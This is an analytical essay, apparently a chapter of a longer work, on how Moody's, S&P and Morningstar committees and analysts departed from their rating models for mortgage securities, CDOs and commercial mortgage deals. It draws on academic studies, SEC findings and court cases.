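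An equation based on S&P's 2002 data predicted fewer defaults on adjustable-rate loans than on fixed-rate loans. S&P found this counter-intuitive and left the equation out of its model. Overriding the statistical result was probably sensible, since borrowers with adjustable rates can face sudden increases in their payments. But Frank Raiter, the former head of S&P's mortgage ratings group, testified that its analysts had developed better methods by 2005 and that S&P had not put them into use.

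### When the same credit score meant a worse loan

A committee that followed its model exactly would still have gotten ratings wrong, because later borrowers were riskier than earlier ones with the same details in their loan files. Lenders can learn hard information about a borrower, such as a credit score, which fits in a spreadsheet and which an investor can verify. The rest is soft information. For example, a loan officer might find out that the borrower's job is at risk, or suspect that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house.

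Soft information takes time to gather. A lender that keeps its loans has a reason to spend that time, because it bears the losses. But a lender that sells its loans to investors gets a price based only on hard information. By 2004 lenders were selling about two thirds of subprime loans in pools, up from 40% before 2000.

In a hypothetical group of 100 mortgage applicants, all have the same credit score and the same loan size relative to the house's value, but 80 have a 5% chance of default and 20 have a 50% chance. A lender that interviews them all and turns away the 20 riskier applicants has a default rate of 5%. A lender that skips the interviews and lends to everybody has a default rate of 14%. A model fitted to the first lender's loans will predict 5% for the second lender's as well, because the credit scores and relative loan sizes in its data are the same for both.

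Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, looked for this change in subprime loans made from 1997 to 2006. If lenders stop using soft information, hard information should explain more of the variation in the interest rates they charge. Credit scores and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house explained 3% of that variation in 1997 and almost 50% by 2006.

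The researchers then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and applied it to later ones. It predicted too few defaults, and the gap widened as lenders sold more of their loans. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and large loans relative to the value of their houses, about whom a careful loan officer could have learned most. They were smaller for borrowers who had fully documented their income and assets. To check the method, Rajan and colleagues also fitted a model to loans from part of the early period and used it to predict defaults on loans from 1999 and 2000, before selling loans had become so common, and the average error was about zero.

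Falling house prices don't fully explain the error, because the model also predicted too few defaults on loans made from 2001 to 2004, while prices were still rising. In a stricter test, the researchers kept re-estimating the model on more recent loans and included the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after each loan. About half the error remained. They tested their own model, not M3, so the result doesn't measure how far off Moody's figures were for this reason. But any model that relied on the same kind of hard information from earlier years was exposed to the same problem.

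This is an example of Goodhart's law that doesn't depend on falsified entries. Even correct credit scores predicted default less well once lenders had stopped screening out the worst borrowers with any given score. The published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), puts more emphasis on the lenders' motives. As lenders sold more of their loans, they had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the characteristics reported to investors, even if other facts about the borrower were bad.

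### Stricter and more lenient than the model

A committee member who knew that lenders had stopped checking their borrowers would have had private information that justified an override. The right response was to require more enhancement than the model's figure, and committees sometimes did. Jay Siegel, who wrote Moody's 2003 description of M3, explained that if a committee often set enhancement a point above the model's figure for a particular lender, it could use the model's figure and add a point. Moody's also told the Senate in 2007 that it had raised its loss expectations and enhancement levels for subprime pools by about 30% between 2003 and 2006, so a pool that would once have needed 20% enhancement would need about 26%.

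But senior managers seem to have paid little attention to the most important reason for being stricter, which was the declining quality of the loans. Jerome Fons, a former managing director, sat on a high-level committee for structured credit. He called the decline the elephant sitting on the table and recalled that nobody ever put it on the committee's agenda.

Moody's committees also overrode the model in issuers' favour. In 2007 Moody's acknowledged in an email to Citigroup that M3 Subprime had given higher figures for a deal than the committee had agreed on, which means the committee had approved the deal with less protection for investors than the model's figures required. Moody's downgraded many of Citigroup's tranches less than a year later. Omidvar and colleagues present this as a favourable adjustment that turned out to be wrong, and it may well have been. But the downgrades alone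 are weak evidence, since Moody's also downgraded most of the mortgage tranches it had rated in 2006. Stronger evidence would include the size of the override and whether similar deals without one did better.

Committees had commercial reasons to be lenient. According to a Moody's email of April 2006, Siegel said in his exit interview that it was hard to keep market share in mortgages because Moody's method meant higher costs for issuers. Richard Michalek, a former senior analyst, testified that the head of structured finance had asked investment banks which analysts were difficult, and had then asked Michalek to explain why he should not be fired. Such testimony comes from people who had left the company, and it can't establish how common this treatment was.

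The evidence for corporate bonds is more systematic. Kisgen, Osborn and Reuter (2016), in *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies*, followed 177 Moody's analysts from 2002 to 2011. They counted 102 promotions and 45 departures that seemed to result from an unfavourable judgement by Moody's. They took it as one sign of accuracy if S&P had disagreed with an analyst's rating and later moved towards it. Analysts counted as pessimistic if they often downgraded firms whose ratings S&P left unchanged, or if their ratings were mostly lower than a statistical model predicted from the firms' finances.

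Moody's rewarded accuracy. Analysts who scored one standard deviation higher on the accuracy index were about 60% more likely to have a good career outcome. But those who were one standard deviation more pessimistic were about 30% less likely to have one, while optimism had no clear effect. Analysts whose downgrades caused especially large falls in share prices also did worse, although a large fall suggests that investors learned something new from the downgrade. In the year after downgrading a firm, Moody's was about 50% more likely to assign it a new analyst.

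Analysts at Moody's had good reason to be accurate, but also a reason to avoid being harsher than others. Kisgen and colleagues studied corporate bonds partly because they expected the incentive for accuracy to be strongest there. Mortgage deals came from a small number of banks that each brought many, so losing one of these clients cost Moody's more. If that reasoning is correct, mortgage analysts were under more pressure to be lenient than Kisgen and colleagues found among corporate bond analysts, but nobody has measured mortgage analysts' promotions in the same way.

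### The downgrades

From 2000 to 2007 Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and gave 90% of them, by value, an Aaa rating. In April 2007 it still projected losses of 6% to 8% on the subprime loans behind the 2006 deals, and did not expect to downgrade many bonds rated A or higher. Investors were already more worried. An index based on the cost of insuring BBB mortgage bonds had fallen from 100 to 67 by late February, almost eight months before Moody's downgraded bonds of that grade in large numbers.

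On 10 July 2007 Moody's downgraded 399 subprime tranches from 2006, worth $5.3 billion. All but one had started at Baa, Moody's equivalent of BBB, or lower. In October it downgraded another 2,506 tranches, worth $33.4 billion. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff found Moody's had downgraded over 90% of the 2006 Baa tranches by the middle of 2008, and about 80% of the Aaa tranches by the middle of 2009. Omidvar and colleagues put the Aaa figure at 83% by mid-2008, but the staff's monthly record shows the Aaa downgrades had barely begun by then. Moody's downgraded $2.5 trillion of mortgage securities between January 2007 and the staff's report in June 2010.

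A downgrade is a change of opinion, not a loss, but many tranches also missed payments. By the middle of 2009, over 80% of the 2006 Baa tranches and just under 10% of the Aaa tranches had missed promised payments of principal. If a tenth of the Aaa tranches lost only 1% of their value, the average loss across all the Aaa tranches would be 0.1%, about 60 times the Aaa limit. The ratings could still have been right if all these losses came from one very unlikely crash, but even on this mild assumption about the losses, the chance of such a crash within five years would have had to be below about 1 in 60.

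The models would not have prevented this. In M3 as Moody's described it in 2003, simulated house prices rose by about 4% a year on average. At that rate, a $200,000 house would be worth about $225,000 after three years, enough to cover a $180,000 mortgage. But by early 2009, national prices had fallen 31% from their peak. A house worth $200,000 at the peak would then sell for $138,000, leaving the lender $42,000 short on the same mortgage, before costs. M3 also simulated worse paths than the average, but Siegel conceded in 2010 that the fall had been more severe than the statistics implied.

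M3 Subprime also came too late to affect most of the ratings that failed. Moody's phased it in for new deals at the end of 2006. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* reports that the agency did not use it to retest the subprime securities it had already rated, although many contained the same kinds of loans. Moody's said the pools' payment records were a better guide than the model. But many of the loans were less than a year old, and their borrowers had never had to refinance in a falling market.

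For the deals that M3 Subprime did cover, the inquiries don't show how much of the shortfall in credit enhancement came from the model and how much from the committees. The investigators published emails about individual deals, but they didn't publish the model's result alongside the committee's decision for a large number of deals. Given the gaps in documentation that the SEC's examiners had found, even Moody's own managers would have struggled to work out how closely the committees' decisions followed the model.

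## Ratings of collateralized debt obligations above the level the model gave

Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the model's results with the final ratings for 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO works like the mortgage deals described above, but its pool contains bonds or company loans. The bonds are often lower tranches of mortgage deals. To set the size of the AAA tranche, an agency's program simulates the pool thousands of times, using each asset's chance of default and the tendency of the assets to default together. The analyst then finds the loss that the pool exceeds only as often as the AAA standard allows. One deal from 2006 held 210 assets, and its AAA standard allowed a failure rate of 0.21%, or 21 runs in 10,000. In the researchers' own simulation, losses exceeded 46.5% of the pool in that share of runs, so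 the other 53.5% could be AAA.

The bank arranging the deal must also simulate the cash flows to show that the tranche would survive such a loss under dozens of combinations of interest rates, recovery rates and default timing. The rating committee then votes.

The 916 deals date from 1997 to 2007, and the records came from one of the three large agencies. The researchers did not name it at first, but Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, identify it as S&P. For each deal, the records describe the pool and give the model's settings and the resulting loss figure. The "adjustment" is the share of the deal that was rated AAA minus the largest share that qualified for AAA under the model.

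The averages and correlations below come from the 2009 draft. The published version, Griffin and Tang (2012), uses the same number of deals and reports the same main pattern. Adjustments were larger where the model allowed less AAA, and deals with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely.

On average, the model allowed 63.4% of a deal to be rated AAA, but 75.5% received that rating. The average adjustment was therefore 12.1 percentage points, and 84% of adjustments were positive. The credit enhancement protecting AAA investors averaged 24.5% of the deal, a third less than the 36.6% implied by the model. Adjustments were smallest in 2003 and 2004, then grew every year, reaching 18.2 points in 2007.

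### How much of the model's result survived

The correlation between the share of a deal the model allowed to be rated AAA and the share that got AAA was only 0.49, because adjustments were largest where the model was strictest. In the fifth of deals with the lowest model results, the model allowed 42.6% on average and the adjustment added 26.8 points, so 69.4% got AAA. In the fifth with the highest results, the model allowed about 85.3% and the adjustment was close to zero, so about the same share got AAA. The two groups differ by 42.7 points in the model's results and by 15.9 points in the final decisions, a pass-through of about 0.37.

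The pattern holds across all 916 deals, not only at the extremes. The draft also gives a correlation of −0.71 between the adjustment and the model's result. Together with the 0.49 correlation, this implies that the final AAA shares varied about 0.73 times as much as the model's results. The final share therefore rose by about 0.36 points (0.49 × 0.73) for each extra point the model allowed.

The pattern is most extreme for CDOs backed by tranches of other CDOs. For the fifth of these CDOs with the lowest model results, the AAA share was 29% under the model, but the committees approved 76%. Someone choosing between AAA tranches could learn little from the size of the cushion about how risky the pool was under the model.

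Measurement error could make committees seem to have departed from the model more than they did. The model results come from the first surveillance report, which S&P's monitoring staff produced after the deal had closed, and may differ from the figures the committees saw. If every committee had followed its model exactly but the later records contained random errors, deals recorded too low would seem to have received generous adjustments, and deals recorded too high would seem to have received harsh ones. Measured pass-through would then be below 1 even without any overrides. But for this to reduce it from 1 to 0.37, random error would have to make up 63% of the variance in the recorded results, which is hard to believe of an agency's own database. If a fifth of the variance is error, the true pass-through is about 0.46. Random errors would also cancel out on average, so they can't explain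 the 12.1 points.

### Whether the committees knew something

A pass-through of 0.37 could still mean that well-informed committees were correcting a poor model, so Griffin and Tang tested whether factors that the agencies said their models left out explained the adjustments. These included an experienced manager, insurance on the senior tranche and a line of credit to cover cash shortfalls. Only 6.1% of the deals had insurance, and 23% had a credit line. The model's result explained about half of the variation in adjustments. Adding the manager's experience, insurance and credit lines to a regression that already included the model's result and the deal's surplus of assets over debts explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation.

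The cash-flow simulation does not seem to explain the committees' adjustments. A pool that earns more interest than it owes can use the surplus to absorb losses, so its AAA tranche can safely be larger than the main model allows. If the committees had relied on the simulation, deals with a wide margin in the cash-flow test should have received larger adjustments, but among the 408 deals with the necessary data, they received smaller ones.

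The committees may still have had reasons that the researchers couldn't measure, so the bonds' later performance matters more than the pass-through. If the adjustments had reflected real strengths, tranches with large adjustments should have held up as well as other AAA tranches, but they did worse. By the end of July 2009, each extra ten points of adjustment had raised the odds of a more severe downgrade by 21% to 38%, depending on what else the regression included. The link remained after the researchers controlled for the year of issue, and it held separately for loan deals and for other deals. Deals with insurance or experienced managers, two features that were supposed to justify leniency, were if anything more likely to be downgraded.

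S&P decided on the downgrades as well as the ratings, which weakens this test. If it went back to its model after the crash, it would have downgraded the most heavily adjusted deals first, even if some of the adjustments had been sensible. Missed payments would be better evidence. Still, an agency with good reasons for its adjustments should have been able to stand by them.

### The rival agency's model

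Griffin and colleagues found a partial explanation for the adjustments by comparing Moody's and S&P's assumptions for 716 CDOs that both agencies had rated. For the same deal, their estimates of the chance of default differed by 30.3% on average, and their default correlations by 57.2%. When put through a common model, these assumptions implied AAA tranches that differed in size by 10.5%, but the two agencies typically gave AAA to a tranche of exactly the same size.

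Each agency got there partly by moving towards the other's result. When Moody's model allowed ten points more AAA than S&P's, S&P raised its own result by seven points. When S&P's assumptions were ten points more lenient, Moody's raised its result by 3.5. Taken literally, the seven-point adjustment means that S&P gave a weight of 0.3 to its own model and 0.7 to Moody's, so Moody's model constrained S&P's decision more than its own did.

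The agencies did not discuss deals with each other, but the banker dealt with both and could tell one what the other had indicated. Before the Dodd-Frank Act reformed American financial regulation in 2010, a bank that disliked a preliminary rating could pay a small fee to end the contract, and investors would never hear of it. Eric Kolchinsky, who had run the Moody's group rating CDOs of asset-backed securities, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had been able to refuse just one particularly questionable deal. That deal's banker went to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

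Later downgrades suggest that each agency had set aside its own first opinion and moved towards its rival's estimate to win the business. When S&P had originally considered a pool riskier than Moody's had, it later downgraded the deal further than Moody's did, and Moody's downgraded further when it had originally seen more risk. Honest analysts might also move towards a rival's estimate, since the average of two estimates is often better than either, but agencies persuaded in this way should not have returned to their first opinions.

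The paper calls this behaviour catering, as opposed to pure rating shopping, in which the agencies keep to their standards. Under pure shopping, a tranche rated AAA by both agencies should be safer than one rated AAA by only one. Investors seem to have believed this, because they accepted lower yields on tranches with two ratings. But among 2,790 CDOs, AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. *The Credit Rating Crisis* had instead reported more downgrades among tranches rated by a single agency, particularly S&P. Its data end in January 2008, before most of the downgrades, so the later result deserves more weight.

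### Leniency before the committee met

The 12.1 points include only adjustments made after the model had produced its result. S&P was also lenient with one of the model's inputs, the default probability it tolerates for each grade. Agencies publish this figure, and the model uses it to size the tranches. Before April 2007, 91.2% of AAA tranches met only S&P's published standard for AA, according to both the draft and published versions of Griffin and Tang. The looser input added about 2.7 points of AAA to the average deal on top of the 12.1, and comparing the model's recorded result with the final rating does not show these extra points.

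From about 1 April 2007, S&P applied the published standard to new deals but kept monitoring older ones by the looser standard. The researchers looked for an announcement of the change and found none. In the published version, they conclude that the adjustments and the looser standard together left the average AAA tranche with the protection appropriate to a BBB rating.

The inputs to the model were favourable too. In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two S&P departments that used the same model. The ratings department dealt with the banks and assigned the original rating. The surveillance department monitored the deal afterwards and did not have to win clients. They had surveillance reports dated within 180 days of the rating for 355 deals.

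Surveillance staff assumed a higher default correlation in 58.6% of these deals and a lower one in 38.9%. They considered the pool at least one notch worse in 36.8% of deals and at least one notch better in 9.9% (a notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from AA to AA−). The loss that a AAA tranche had to withstand rose by 1.6 percentage points on average, from 32.5% of the pool. With the new figures, 19.7% of the deals had at least one AAA tranche that no longer passed S&P's own test. S&P had not downgraded any of these tranches by the date of the surveillance report.

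The differences were just as clear for deals whose pools were already complete when the agency assigned the rating, so they do not seem to come from assets that CDO managers often buy afterwards. They were also present before 2007. The gap in correlations was close to zero in the early years and grew from 2005 onwards. Deals with a larger gap later had more severe downgrades, so the surveillance staff had the better figures.

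The same gap affects the estimate of 12.1 points, because the 2009 draft measures adjustments from surveillance figures, while the committees worked from the ratings department's more favourable ones. If the gap of 1.6 points was typical, a committee would have thought it was adding about 10.5 points, and the other 1.6 would already have come from the ratings department's inputs.

### The agencies' defence and the SEC's examination

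Deven Sharma, the president of S&P, told Congress in October 2008 that there was no evidence of misconduct by its analysts and that the SEC had found no sign of S&P compromising its standards to please issuers. He said almost nobody had anticipated what was happening to the housing market. The agencies conceded that they had assumed too little correlation between defaults, but maintained that they had extrapolated honestly from the past.

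They had a point about disclosure as well. Fitch, the third large agency, wrote in 2006 that its ratings resulted from "a formal committee process and not simply model output", and the others published similar statements. An investor who read the documents knew that a committee could depart from the model. But the documents did not show how far the committee had departed from the model in a particular deal, or that committees nearly always departed from it in the same direction.

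Honest extrapolation from history doesn't explain why the two departments differed. Both had access to the same history, but the one that dealt with clients assumed less correlation.

SEC staff spent ten months examining the three agencies and collected more than two million emails, only a few of which were embarrassing. In the best known, an analyst complained that the model captured less than half of a deal's risk, but that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". The lack of further evidence is less reassuring than Sharma suggested, because the agencies' records were incomplete. The SEC (2008) found that none of them had comprehensive written procedures for rating mortgage securities and CDOs. Their files sometimes omitted the reasons for "out of model" adjustments, the reasons for a committee's decision, or even who had taken part in it. Without a recorded reason, an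 examiner can't tell a well-founded adjustment from a favour to a client. Griffin and Tang had to calculate the adjustments by subtraction, and knew of no established name for them.

The SEC's staff also judged the agencies' surveillance less thorough than their initial ratings, yet S&P's surveillance figures predicted downgrades better. The surveillance department probably had fewer people and less money, but it also had less reason to want a particular answer.

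### A coding error at Moody's

In early 2007, a model's result at Moody's changed while everything else about the bond stayed the same, which is rare. A report of investigation by the SEC (2010) describes how the rating committee responded.

The bonds were constant proportion debt obligations (CPDOs), a new product whose issuer used leverage to sell insurance against defaults by large companies. The issuer promised investors two percentage points more than the standard interbank rate for ten years. Moody's had no model for CPDOs, so it wrote one in the summer of 2006 and gave the first bonds an Aaa rating that September. By the end of the year it had rated the bonds of twelve issuers.

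In January 2007 an investment bank's model gave a different result from Moody's model. A Moody's analyst in New York investigated and found a coding error that had raised Moody's result by 1.5 to 3.5 notches for eleven of the twelve issuers, whose notes were worth just under $1 billion. Moody's corrected the program on 12 February, but its European rating committee did not change the ratings.

In an email on 24 January, a committee member was inclined to "accept unstressed parameters that are within possible ranges" so that nobody would suspect a bug. This would let the committee choose milder settings until the corrected model returned something close to the old rating. On 27 April the committee voted against a downgrade. The notes were performing well, and the members saw no way to justify a lower rating without announcing the error. They also considered the bad press Moody's was already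 getting in Europe, the effect on investors who had relied on the ratings, and their wish not to prove a competitor's criticism right. Moody's own rules forbade them to consider any of these three things.

The corrected result had therefore moved by up to 3.5 notches, but the ratings had not changed. The committee began to downgrade the notes in January 2008, citing market movements since its vote, and did not mention the error. The *Financial Times* revealed the error in May 2008. After an internal investigation, Moody's dismissed the group's managing director and two team managing directors.

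Fortune's *SEC drops Moody's fraud case* (2010) reports that the SEC's staff had recommended a civil case against Moody's. The commission decided against a fraud action because its jurisdiction was uncertain, as the committee had met in France and Britain, and published its findings as a warning to the whole industry.

This committee's members were senior, and they knew exactly what the model's error was and in which direction it skewed the ratings. In most of the cases discussed so far, the people who overrode the model might have had private information that would excuse it. Here the only private information was that the rating was too high. This is a single episode, though, in which the committee decided to leave existing ratings in place, and committees may find it easier to ignore a model when doing so requires no action.

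### Too much reliance on models, or too little

Many accounts of the crisis blame the agencies for trusting their models too much. Benmelech and Dlugosz, in the published version of *The Credit Rating Crisis* (2010), write that the ratings of new structured products depended on cash-flow simulations that were prone to error. If many deals look alike, an error in the model affects all of them. Analysts from Moody's and S&P told the Senate subcommittee that they relied heavily on their models' results. Both agencies seem to have accepted at least part of this criticism. In 2009 S&P proposed putting more weight on qualitative analysis, and Moody's also stressed qualitative factors in its new approach.

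Griffin and Tang thought this was a step in the wrong direction, because the model's direct results had been more accurate than the ratings. Their evidence shows that the committees' adjustments made the ratings worse, but not that the model was good. A comparison across types of deal suggests that the model was very bad for some of them.

| Type of CDO | Deals | Average adjustment (points) | AAA ratings downgraded by July 2009 |
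|---|---|---|---|
| Company loans | 393 | 16.0 | 30.0% |
| Asset-backed securities, mostly mortgage bonds | 373 | 8.1 | 78.6% |
| Bonds | 96 | 10.4 | 24.0% |
| Tranches of other CDOs | 54 | 14.7 | 63.0% |

The deals backed by mortgage bonds received the smallest adjustments and had by far the most downgrades. If the committees had followed the model exactly, AAA investors in an average deal of this type would have had a cushion against losses of about 28% instead of 20%. The extra eight points would have done little to protect them in a deal backed by Baa mortgage tranches from 2006, because most of those tranches missed payments.

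The fault was probably in the inputs. A CDO model uses the existing ratings of the bonds in the pool to measure their risk. As the previous section describes, the agencies had assigned these ratings by comparison with earlier deals and with many concessions to the banks. A committee that accepted the model's result without question was therefore relying on the judgment of the committees that had rated the bonds as much as on mathematics.

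The model's correlation assumptions, like the committees' adjustments, made the AAA tranche too large. Luo and Tang estimated a model with a hidden common factor, which can raise the risk of many defaults at once. With enough historical data, their model would have reduced the amount of AAA CDO securities by 12% on average, and its results helped to predict the downgrades. If this means 12% of the existing AAA amount, the reduction is about nine percentage points of an average deal, similar in size to the committees' adjustments.

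Strict obedience to the model would also have given banks even more reason to fill their pools with assets that the program rated as better than they were, though the data can't show this effect. The agencies gave banks their software free of charge, so a bank could test a pool before it asked for a rating. *Lemons and CDOs* (2012), which draws on a record of all the assets in 528 CDOs, supports the view that banks designed deals to exploit simplistic rating models. Griffin and colleagues also found signs that banks built deals to suit Moody's model more often than S&P's. A committee could in principle have noticed this and asked for a thicker cushion, but the 916 deals suggest that committees seldom did, since 84% of adjustments went the other way.

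The critics of models are right about why mortgage CDOs collapsed, but giving the same committees more discretion under the same commercial pressure would not have solved the problem. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* reports that analysts at both agencies knew about the growing risks in the mortgage market, and that the agencies began warning the public as early as 2003. The analysts had useful private information, but it rarely affected the ratings.

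### Company loans, then and since

Deals backed by company loans, known as collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), are the hardest to judge. They had the largest adjustments in the sample. The model required a cushion of about 43% and the committees approved 27%, yet by July 2009 the agencies had downgraded fewer than a third of the AAA ratings, although a further round of downgrades was under way. The model may have been too strict for these loans, in which case some general leniency was justified. But the committees don't seem to have known which deals deserved it, because larger adjustments were more strongly linked to later downgrades among CLOs than among the other types.

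CLOs outlived the crisis, but the 2020 pandemic put new strain on their ratings. Griffin and Nickerson (2020) found that 8% of AAA tranches did not meet S&P's modelling criteria. Both researchers disclose that they consult on credit ratings, and Griffin owns the firms involved. The shortfall need not be the result of a generous committee, since a tranche can meet the criteria when it is new and fail them after its borrowers run into trouble. An agency may also be right to wait to see whether a sudden shock passes before it changes a rating. However, waiting is still a departure from the model, and investors cannot tell from an unchanged rating that anyone has made a decision.

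## Analyst adjustments inside commercial mortgage rating models after 2010

Griffin and Tang measured adjustments to CDO ratings by comparing the model's result with the final rating. That comparison misses adjustments analysts make inside the model, by changing its settings to get the result they want. The SEC (2021) alleged that analysts at Morningstar Credit Ratings, a smaller agency, did this in 30 deals worth $30 billion that the agency rated in 2015 and 2016.

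The deals were commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS), whose pools contain loans on offices, shops, hotels and other business property. Judgement about single loans is easier to justify here than in a subprime pool with thousands of small mortgages. *In the Matter of Barbara Duka* (Grimes, 2017), an administrative judge's decision in a dispute about S&P's ratings, cites one expert's estimate that the ten largest loans make up over 30% of the pool in the most common type of CMBS, and another's that they make up at least half. An analyst who learns that the main tenant of a large office building is about to leave therefore knows something that matters to the whole deal.

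### Changing the stresses loan by loan

Morningstar's model tested how each property would fare in a bad economy. It reduced the property's yearly cash flow and raised its capitalization rate, which is the yearly cash flow divided by the property's value. When buyers demand a higher rate, they pay less for the same rent. If a property earns *C* a year at a capitalization rate of *r*, and the model cuts the cash flow by a share *s* and adds *t* to the rate, the stressed value is

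*C*(1 − *s*) / (*r* + *t*).

Suppose a building earns $10 million a year and carries a $90 million loan. At a capitalization rate of 8%, it is worth $125 million. If the model cuts the cash flow by 20% and raises the rate to 10%, the building is worth $80 million and the lender loses $10 million. If an analyst then changes the cut to 15% and the higher rate to 9.5%, the building is worth about $89.5 million. These two seemingly small changes reduce the loss by about 95%, to roughly $0.5 million.

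According to the SEC's complaint, Morningstar let analysts change the stresses for individual loans, did not tell investors this, and had no effective internal controls over the changes.

According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, the SEC alleged that the adjustments let Morningstar give investment-grade ratings to bonds that did not otherwise qualify for them. Many institutions are not allowed to buy bonds rated below BBB−, the lowest investment grade.

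Modest changes to the stresses can greatly affect a thin class of bonds, or tranche. Suppose a $1 billion deal includes a $50 million class, and the classes below it can absorb the first $60 million of losses. If easing the stresses reduced the pool's losses in the stressed scenario from $110 million to $60 million, or by 5% of the pool's value, the holders of this class would go from losing everything to losing nothing. The same change would matter much less to a AAA class with far more bonds below it to absorb losses.

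The SEC alleged that Morningstar's analysts frequently eased the model's stresses and that this lowered the credit enhancement required for many of its ratings. An analyst with private information about individual buildings should sometimes find that a building is worse than the model assumes. If the adjustments mostly ease the stresses, either the model is generally too strict or the analysts prefer higher ratings.

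Analysts may also sincerely believe that the standard stresses are too harsh for every loan. But that is an objection to the model, which an agency can address by changing the model for every deal and telling investors about the change.

Analysts who can change the stresses freely could use them to bring a deal's rating into line with those of similar deals, regardless of the condition of its properties. Earlier ratings would then set the standard for new ones, as in Moody's benchmarking of subprime pools, but the file would show that the committee had followed its model exactly.

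These are allegations, and they compare the published ratings with the ratings the model would otherwise have given, which may have been wrong. The SEC did not need evidence of how the bonds later performed, like the evidence Griffin and Tang had for CDOs, because its case was about what Morningstar told investors and how it supervised its analysts.

### Disclosure without control over the method

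American law requires a registered rating agency to describe its methods publicly and to follow them. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the agency must also maintain, enforce and document effective internal controls over how it applies those methods. The law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. SEC staff (2025) accordingly write in their annual report on the agencies that they do not assess the quality of an agency's models and that registration is not an endorsement.

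Morningstar relied on this prohibition in its defence. According to CFO, the company replied that it had followed the rules and that the SEC was overstepping by trying to regulate the substance of rating methods.

The reply is a weak answer to the disclosure charge. Morningstar had published a short overview of its method and a longer description of the model (Sherry 2022). An agency that tells investors how its model stresses a loan, but not that analysts can change the stress, has described its method incompletely. Requiring the agency to disclose these adjustments does not dictate how it rates bonds.

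The company had a better argument about internal controls. If the SEC may require criteria for adjustments or limit their size, it comes close to deciding how much discretion a rating method should allow. But if a method lets analysts enter any number for any reason, a supervisor has nothing to check those numbers against. Because analysts cannot violate such a method, an agency can hardly show that they follow it.

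In January 2022 Ronnie Abrams, a federal judge in New York, allowed both charges to go ahead. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that she found it plausible that Morningstar had failed to give users a general understanding of its method and had lacked effective controls. She dismissed a third charge, that Morningstar had not identified which version of its method it used, and refused the SEC's request for an injunction. According to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Sues Morningstar's Former Credit Ratings Agency* (2021), Morningstar's rating agency had retired the method in 2018 and closed in November 2020.

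At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would break the law. The case never reached trial. In June 2022 Morningstar Credit Ratings consented to a judgment without admitting or denying the allegations, and the SEC (2022) announced a $1.15 million penalty, about $38,000 for each of the 30 deals. For comparison, an issuer that pays one percentage point less interest on $50 million of bonds saves $500,000 a year.

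The adjustments may have had a commercial purpose, since issuers choose the agency and gain from higher ratings. In May 2020 Morningstar also paid $3.5 million to settle a separate SEC investigation into whether it had mixed ratings work with sales and marketing. But neither fact shows why an analyst eased the stresses in a particular deal. A judge heard evidence about motive in only one of these cases, which concerned S&P, and he found no commercial purpose.

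### The dispute over S&P's 2011 ratings

After the financial crisis, S&P tried to make its commercial mortgage ratings stricter and easier to check. It hired Mark Adelson as chief credit officer and separated the staff who negotiated fees from those who set ratings. Adelson wanted an outside analyst using S&P's published criteria to come within a notch of S&P's rating at least half the time. He concluded from historical research that a standard pool needed 19% credit enhancement for a AAA rating. S&P published criteria on this basis in June 2009. Issuers and investors considered them too conservative, and one had already called a proposed level of 20% "arbitrary and irresponsible".

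The dispute concerned a single setting, the loan constant, which is a borrower's yearly payment of interest and principal as a percentage of the loan. S&P's model divided a property's cash flow by the yearly payment to get the debt service coverage ratio. It generally counted a loan as defaulting if this ratio was below 1 and the loan exceeded the property's value. An analyst can use the constant in the loan contract or a higher one that simulates bad economic conditions.

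A hypothetical $100 million office loan with a contractual constant of 6% requires payments of $6 million a year. The model expects the property to earn $7.5 million a year and to be worth less than the loan. Coverage is therefore 1.25, and the loan does not default. The 2009 criteria listed a constant of 8.25% for offices, which would raise the payment to $8.25 million and lower coverage to 0.91, so the loan would default. An even blend of the two constants gives a payment of $7.125 million and coverage of 1.05, which is enough to avoid default.

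In late 2010 S&P's commercial mortgage group, led by Barbara Duka, began to use a blend. Between February and July 2011 it published reports on eight new deals without mentioning the change. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barbara Duka* (2018), credit enhancement in seven of the eight deals was 4.37 to 7.5 percentage points lower than under the disclosed method, a reduction of between 25% and 55%. Changing one setting produced these large differences without a committee having to override the model.

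The SEC's enforcement staff accused Duka of fraud, saying she had loosened the method to win business. S&P settled its part of the case in January 2015. National Mortgage News' *S&P agrees to one-year ban from rating conduit CMBS* reports that the agency accepted a one-year ban from rating the most common type of commercial mortgage deal. Duka contested the charges. After a nine-day hearing, Grimes found that she had changed the method because she believed the change was analytically justified, and he found no evidence of a commercial purpose. He dismissed the fraud charges but found that she had negligently failed to make sure the reports to investors disclosed the change.

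One reason to take the analytical explanation seriously is that the stricter constants had little support. Eric Thompson, who ran the group that monitored existing ratings, testified that the criteria committee had written numbers on a whiteboard, revised them and settled on the final list. The minutes contain no discussion of how the committee chose the numbers, and Grimes concluded that it chose them because they seemed appropriate. The model therefore relied on the committee's judgement before anybody adjusted it, and an analyst who questioned the constants was questioning that judgement more than any statistical finding.

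It was also unclear whether the criteria required these constants. The 2009 article listed them in a table describing a typical pool, which served as a benchmark, but did not state that analysts would apply them to real deals. A worked example elsewhere in the article used an office building's contractual constant of about 7.98% instead of the table's 8.25%. Duka thought the article called for contractual constants. Thompson expected S&P to use the listed ones, although he wrote in an email in December 2010 that the criteria did not require them. Adelson, who had wanted the criteria to make S&P's ratings transparent, called the article "lousy" at the hearing.

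S&P's internal rules had a similar weakness. A change to the criteria had to go through five steps, from a proposal to periodic review, but an "interpretation" of the criteria in a particular circumstance did not. Adelson thought interpretations were for one-off situations, and that S&P should publish new criteria if an issue was likely to recur. But he conceded that his subordinates had learned of this distinction only later, and Duka's lawyer showed that some interpretations had applied to more than one deal. Unless an agency says when repeated exceptions become a new method, its staff can replace the method without following the procedure for changing it.

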